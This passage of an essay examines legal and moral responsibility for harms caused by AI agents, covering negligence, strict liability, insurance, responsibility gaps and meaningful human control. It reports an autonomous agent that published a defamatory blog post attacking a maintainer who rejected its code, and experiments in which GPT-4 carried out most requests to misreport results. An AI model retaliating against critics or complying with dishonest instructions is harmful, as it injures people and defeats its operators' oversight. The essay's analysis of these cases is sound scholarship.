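Suppose a dangerous dosing error causes $60,000 of harm on average. Having a pharmacist check an agent's order costs $2 and catches 80% of such errors.

| Who fills the changed prescription | Dangerous errors | Expected harm per prescription |
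|---|---|---|
| Early agent, unchecked | 1 in 5,000 | $12.00 |
| Pharmacist alone | 1 in 10,000 | $6.00 |
| Improved agent, unchecked | 1 in 50,000 | $1.20 |

A $2 check on the early agent prevents $9.60 of expected harm, so a pharmacy that skips it is negligent. The same check on the improved agent prevents only 96 cents of expected harm, so skipping it is reasonable. Ana therefore has a good negligence claim against the pharmacy if the early agent injured her, but probably no such claim if the improved agent caused the same injury.

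The formula also applies to the decision not to use the machine. The improved agent prevents $4.80 of expected harm per prescription. If it costs 50 cents more per prescription than the pharmacist alone, a pharmacy that still relies on people could be negligent for failing to delegate.

Courts rarely calculate like this, and in medicine they usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do. This slows the change, because a doctor who avoids AI is safe from criticism while most colleagues avoid it too. But common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none. The same reasoning would count against OpenAI's point that every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, if the whole industry had neglected a reasonable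 precaution.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is clearly better. They worry that a doctor who wrongly overrides the machine will be easy to sue, while one who follows it will have a ready defence. Hospitals might then stop paying for human diagnosis, leaving fewer doctors able to notice a machine's mistakes and fewer human diagnoses to train later machines on. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau propose changing the law to require that doctors stay meaningfully involved.

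Requiring a doctor's decision in every case, as that proposal does, can make results worse. If doctors overrule a system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, patients are harmed so that doctors can maintain their skills. The Swedish screening trial suggests that radiologists using AI can do better than radiologists without it, but it didn't test the software alone. A more limited rule would require hospitals to keep enough doctors in practice to audit the system, without requiring a doctor to decide every case.

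Courts will also judge old technology. The Benavides crash happened in 2019, the jury decided in 2025, and the appeal is still pending. If a case about a 2026 agent takes as long, judges in 2033 will have to work out what was reasonable when agents were far less capable. They should judge the pharmacy by what it could have known and bought at the time. Similarly, under the European Union's directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one has since become available.

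### Whether existing law is enough

The cases so far support the view that courts can handle these disputes under existing law. Moffatt won under ordinary negligence rules, the Benavides jury divided fault between a person and a machine's maker, and Mobley's claims rest on decades-old statutes. No company in these cases escaped liability simply by blaming its software.

But these are claims that somebody was able to bring. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot said. Few people have sued employers over hiring software, and experts quoted in the Reuters report suggest that many applicants don't know employers use it. Claims are expensive too. The Benavides plaintiffs needed several expert witnesses and more than four years to reach a verdict, and nobody would spend that much to recover $5,000. Better access to evidence would help with both problems, and the EU's disclosure rule is a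 sensible model.

If the improved agent injured Ana, she couldn't recover for negligence, because the evidence would show that everyone took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the pharmacy would owe her $60,000 whether or not it had been careless. That averages $1.20 per prescription, which the pharmacy could add to its prices. Strict liability wouldn't make each prescription safer, because the pharmacy still wouldn't pay $2 for a check that saves 96 cents. But it would move the cost of the injury from the patient to the business that profits from the agent, which would then have a reason to use agents only where they are worth their full cost.

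One objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the same even about the Benavides verdict. The concern is more serious if the strict rule applies only to machines. Suppose patients can prove negligence in one in ten of a pharmacist's errors. The pharmacy then pays an average of 60 cents per prescription for its staff's mistakes and $1.20 for the agent's, although the agent makes a fifth as many. It would have a financial reason to keep using its staff, the more dangerous option. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the pharmacy strictly liable for dosing errors whether its staff or the agent makes them.

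Custers and colleagues suggest a middle course between the two systems. Everyone involved in developing, supplying and using the technology would be liable unless they proved that they owed no duty of care. A company that played a small part in the harm could owe a small share. Ana wouldn't have to work out which of her three defendants was at fault. The researchers accept that this might discourage innovation, and they would leave the details to later court decisions. Small suppliers would suffer most, since they might have to defend themselves in cases about products they barely influenced.

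None of these rules helps the victim if the defendant has no money, which is the main argument for compulsory insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. Car insurance is a precedent, but car insurers set premiums from long records of many separate accidents. AI models change every few months, and thousands of pharmacies may use the same one. A single fault could injure patients at all of them in the same week, so an insurer can't assume that most of its customers won't make a claim that year. Cover for ordinary errors looks feasible, but the largest losses would probably need a cap or government support.

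The European Parliament's legal affairs committee also suggested making AI systems and robots legal persons, with rights and duties. Custers and colleagues report that the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda. Its supporters can point out that companies are legal persons too, and that a victim could sue an agent directly when nobody can find its owner. But an agent can pay only what somebody has given it. If the pharmacy could set up its agent as a separate legal person with $10,000, Ana would lose $50,000 that she could otherwise have claimed from the chain. A law that required a large enough fund, or kept the owner liable as well, would prevent this, but compulsory insurance could do the same without making the agent a legal person.

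## Moral responsibility for what a machine was left to do

An insurer could pay Ana her $60,000 without anybody deciding whether the pharmacy had wronged her, but she might still want to know who was to blame. Philosophers disagree about how often nobody will be to blame, and about whether that would matter. A case from February 2026 is a useful test of their arguments because the people involved have published so much about it.

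### The agent and the maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster, and he rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site The Shamblog, that the project requires a human to take part in every new contribution, and that he had prepared this task as an exercise for beginners. After the rejection, the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

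For days nobody knew who was running the agent. Activity records on The Shamblog show it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in, which suggests that no person was directing each step. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described a "social experiment". The agent ran on a program called OpenClaw, and the operator rotated models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

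The Shamblog quotes the operator's usual reply when the agent reported a comment on its work: "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and Shambaugh believes this. But the operator then left the agent running for another six days.

### Matthias on machines that learn

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has four steps.

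1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while in use acts partly on things nobody put into it, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

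Matthias thinks the instructions for an ordinary product pass control from its maker to its user. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Nobody can write such instructions for a machine whose behaviour keeps changing. He imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child, and a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The lift's maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but can't predict who will have to wait along the way. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so those errors aren't simply defects.

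Matthias argues in a footnote that even if the maker knows that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't help assign responsibility, because a statistic doesn't rule out an error. But people often answer for risks they know only as statistics. A driver who speeds through a village is responsible for the danger, even without knowing whether the car will hit anyone.

Today's models also differ from the machines Matthias had in mind, because their parameters usually stay fixed while people use them. The part of MJ Rathbun that could change was SOUL.md, a file of a few hundred words that described the agent's personality. It included the description "scientific programming God", an instruction not to stand down and an invitation to rewrite the file as the agent learned. The operator later admitted not knowing which lines the models had added or altered, but could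 have read the whole file in two minutes. Matthias's engineers couldn't inspect what their neural networks had learned.

### Sparrow on weapons that choose

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this without malfunctioning, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime.

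Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since an artillery officer answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that comparison for the weapons of his time, but thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then answer for a decision that someone or something else had made. The last candidate is the machine itself, which can't be punished.

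He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He writes that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how a decision-maker can be independent and still not responsible. Their commanders don't fully control them, yet the children are too young to blame. The comparison can also be used against him. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. The children's limited understanding made Lubanga's conduct worse. Sparrow could reply that the court convicted Lubanga of using the children, not of what they did to others, so there might still be nobody responsible for a particular killing. That difference is real, but it's hard to see why the families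 of the dead should find blame for using the children so much less satisfying than blame for the killing itself.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance. A general who freely accepts this responsibility has little reason to complain later that it is unfair, and victims' families would know whom to question. But accepting responsibility doesn't put the general at fault, so it works better as a promise to explain and resign than as a basis for guilt.

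### Blame for taking the risk

Several philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or at least that they are common. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017) that everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for these cases. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when the gaps occur and why they would be bad. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp hold in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that harms from such machines are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others.

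The central idea is that a person who delegates a task to a machine can be responsible without foreseeing what the machine will do. Running a system whose behaviour nobody can predict is a choice, and the person making it usually knows the system is unpredictable and could decide otherwise. If the risk was unreasonable, that person is to blame for taking it. If the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, nor should anyone be. Matthias himself says that when a careful technician loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, society bears the cost.

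The table applies this to the attack on Shambaugh.

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | That the agent posted in public without review; after publication, what it had posted | The agent's instructions, accounts and blog, and whether it kept running |
| The makers of OpenClaw | That agents could rewrite their own personality files, since the default file invites them to; presumably nothing about this agent | The default file and the program's safeguards, but not a copy already running elsewhere |
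| The models' developers | That models can write abusive text; each saw only part of this agent's activity | How readily their models refuse, and who may use them |

The operator may not have foreseen an attack on a named volunteer, which Shambaugh calls the first case of its kind. But the operator could have foreseen that an agent told to hold strong opinions, answer its critics and blog often would eventually publish something unfair. Having a person read each post before it was published would have taken a few minutes a day. So the operator was careless before the attack, though perhaps only mildly. The six days afterwards are much harder to excuse, because by then the operator knew what the agent had done and could have switched it off at any moment. The operator wrote "I do not know why" it happened, which may well be true but doesn't justify leaving the agent on.

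The case for blaming the companies is weaker. OpenClaw's default file encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and its makers could have expected some agents to drift. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked through their websites, which suggests that developers can prevent at least some of this behavior. Nobody has said publicly which model wrote the post.

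The argument from risk therefore works well here, and I can't find a harm in this case for which someone should clearly be to blame but no one is.

Blaming the operator for carelessness works less well when the harm is out of proportion to the fault. Suppose a thousand people run equally careless agents and one agent destroys somebody's career. All thousand operators took the same risk. If they deserve equal blame, none of them can deserve much, and the victim will think that far too little. If the unlucky one deserves more, guilt depends on luck. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would count such a shortfall in blame as a kind of responsibility gap, if one ever occurred. But the same puzzle arises with two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills someone. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise trace the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than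 to advanced technology. AI may still make the puzzle more common.

### Many culprits and few explanations

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. On this view, the difficulty is the practical one of working out what each of them owes.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, by Lauwaert and Oimann, helps to separate true responsibility gaps, where investigators could learn every fact and still find nobody to blame, from cases where blame exists but is hard to trace or divide. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, but you will never find out who. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted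 no warning lights. Many people were at fault, and it was hard to say how much blame each deserved.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh was in the same position as the person with gum on their shoe. Kiener's description also fits his case, since several parties skipped easy precautions. Criticising OpenClaw's makers doesn't reduce the operator's blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. But there is an abundance of responsibility only if each person knew enough and controlled enough. When everyone has taken reasonable care, no one becomes culpable just by having contributed to the harm.

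Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to the people affected why something happened. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain to citizens what a government system did. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system don't see, or can't fulfil, their duty to prevent harm.

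Shambaugh has someone to blame, but he still doesn't know why the agent attacked him. The operator can't say, and reading SOUL.md gives only a plausible guess. Finding a culprit doesn't necessarily fill the other gaps.

Accountability worked for another mistake in the same affair. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised publicly. The article carried the reporter's name, so readers knew whom to complain to. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators. Such rules would greatly reduce anonymity, but they wouldn't help an operator explain what a model did.

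### Delegating so as not to say it

In the argument about risk, people who delegate accept uncertainty to get work done. Experiments suggest that people also use that uncertainty to get what they would be ashamed to ask for.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

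| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | Say which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training examples | Choose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

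A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results among those who did.

People don't seem to have set the dial at random. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so random choice would have made 14% of people honest, close to the 15% observed. But it would also have put only one in six of the cheats at full profit, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of them went that far. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The exact 15% is less trustworthy than the broader finding that people cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating.

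When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people. But human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar game about paying tax to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%. A dishonest manager who can delegate to a compliant machine no longer needs to find a willing subordinate.

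Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' cheating most by adding a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. That requires someone to anticipate each kind of dishonesty, and a user who wants to cheat won't add the sentence. The models tested ranged from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often, though there is less reason to think that people's behavior has changed.

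Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Generous people were more likely to choose ChatGPT, so a preference for it among selfish people does not explain the gap. A control group had the same choices, but with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, to isolate the effect of seeming to share the decision with an agent. People who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were more likely to involve it.

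People may accept delegation to a machine as an excuse. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding behind machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

None of these participants was in a responsibility gap. Someone who turns the dial to full profit knows enough about what will follow to be responsible for it, and choosing to remain ignorant is no excuse, just as not bothering to read the sign was no excuse for John in the gym. The experiments do show why a loose belief in responsibility gaps could be harmful, since people who think the machine shares the blame seem more willing to use it for selfish ends.

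They also count against a broad reading of John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, the doctor must leave one to die and may carry the burden for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden with little lost. This seems right where every option is defensible and the public knows the rule, although a lottery would do as well and somebody still has to approve the rule. But people may claim the same relief for choices that are merely embarrassing.

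### Meaningful human control

If responsibility needs knowledge and control, one remedy is to require that people keep both. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" for this requirement in the 2010s. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A weapon whose commander wants to spare people who surrender has to recognise surrender and hold its fire.
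- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they may have to answer for its effects.

Having a person in the loop is not enough, and it isn't always necessary. An officer who approves a target every ten seconds on a computer's recommendation can't know whether the weapon is tracking anything that matters. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, using the example of fighter pilots who rely on software to tell friend from foe. By contrast, a ship's defence system that fires automatically might meet both conditions if its crew understands it well and switches it on only against missiles over empty sea.

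MJ Rathbun failed on tracking. Its operator wanted bugs fixed and had told the agent not to be unpleasant, but it did little to obey that instruction. Whether it also failed on tracing is less clear, because one person was in charge and understood in general what the agent could do, but had arranged not to follow what it was doing. The operator could have improved both tracking and tracing by reviewing the agent's posts.

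Governments have been slow to regulate autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, which may or may not be binding. By the same account, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

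Even a non-binding text could make responsibility easier to assign, because a commander who ignored an agreed standard could hardly claim that nobody had known better. Enforcing a rule that requires human approval will be harder, because countries that follow it would be slower to act than those that cheat. Sparrow expected that once one country had weapons that could fight without such approval, its rivals would feel strong pressure to copy them, since approval takes time and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

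### What rising capability does to the gap

*AI and Responsibility* starts from the observation that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand. But better machines don't necessarily widen the gap in responsibility, because their results can become easier to predict even as their steps become harder to follow. For example, a computer has checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although the original version was far too long for anyone to read in full.

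A person may need only a reliable error rate to decide whether a risk was reasonable. Suppose an ambulance service takes 100,000 calls a year. When people rank the calls by urgency, 25 patients die each year because of mistakes, and in five of those cases a dispatcher was careless. Software ranking the same calls makes ten fatal mistakes a year, and its owners have tested and monitored it properly.

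| Who ranks the calls | Deaths from mistakes | Deaths with someone to blame | Deaths with nobody to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Software | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the software, the share of these deaths for which nobody is to blame rises from 80% to 100%, but their number halves. Anyone who counts each death without a culprit as a responsibility gap should conclude that the software has reduced the problem. It would be perverse to bring back the careless dispatchers so that more families had someone to blame.

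When a model mishandles an emergency call, the families lose the explanation that a human dispatcher could at least have given, such as that the caller sounded calm. The model can also produce a reason, but it may not be what caused the mistake.

More capable agents also take on longer tasks with vaguer instructions. MJ Rathbun's main assignment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, left a great deal open. An agent with more skills can go wrong in more ways that its operator never considered. But each public failure makes the next one easier to foresee. In February 2026 an operator could perhaps say that an agent attacking a reviewer was unheard of. By March, operators could no longer say that. I therefore expect that blaming people for how they use agents will get easier, even as explaining any single thing an agent does gets harder.

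### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because he thinks responsibility means being a fit target for punishment, and punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that gave people reason to pity it, and to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He adds that building such robots would defeat the purpose of using robots in battle, because losing them would be as bad as losing soldiers.

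Lauwaert and Oimann also think there is no point in blaming something that blame can't affect. They treat the capacity to be affected as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. They think today's machines don't meet even this condition, but they acknowledge that moral practices change.

The best counterargument is that people often blame companies, even though a company feels nothing apart from what its staff feel. Blame seems to depend on the company's ability to take account of reasons, respond to criticism and behave differently afterwards. AI agents can do some of this. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to Sparrow's objection and argues that there can be reasons to punish the machines themselves. If responsiveness to reasons is enough, more capable models will come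 closer to qualifying for blame, whether or not they ever feel anything.

MJ Rathbun shows how far AI agents still are from being responsible for what they do. After the negative feedback, its operator told it to act more professionally, much as a manager might. But a company keeps its name, records and property while its staff change, whereas this agent ran on several models in turn under one name, and anyone with access to its personality file could edit it. It is unclear whether a critic would be blaming the name, the models or the personality. Rewriting the file would also have worked far better than a reprimand, and that was the operator's job.

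*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) places responsibility with people and institutions, and regards ethical failures in AI as failures of governance. That is the safer view for now, given how readily people in the experiments used a machine to ease their consciences. It would also hold if machines somehow became moral agents. A person who hires a burglar is guilty of the burglary even though the burglar chose freely, and an operator who delegated to such a machine would be in the same position. This counts against Sparrow's claim that if something acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does.
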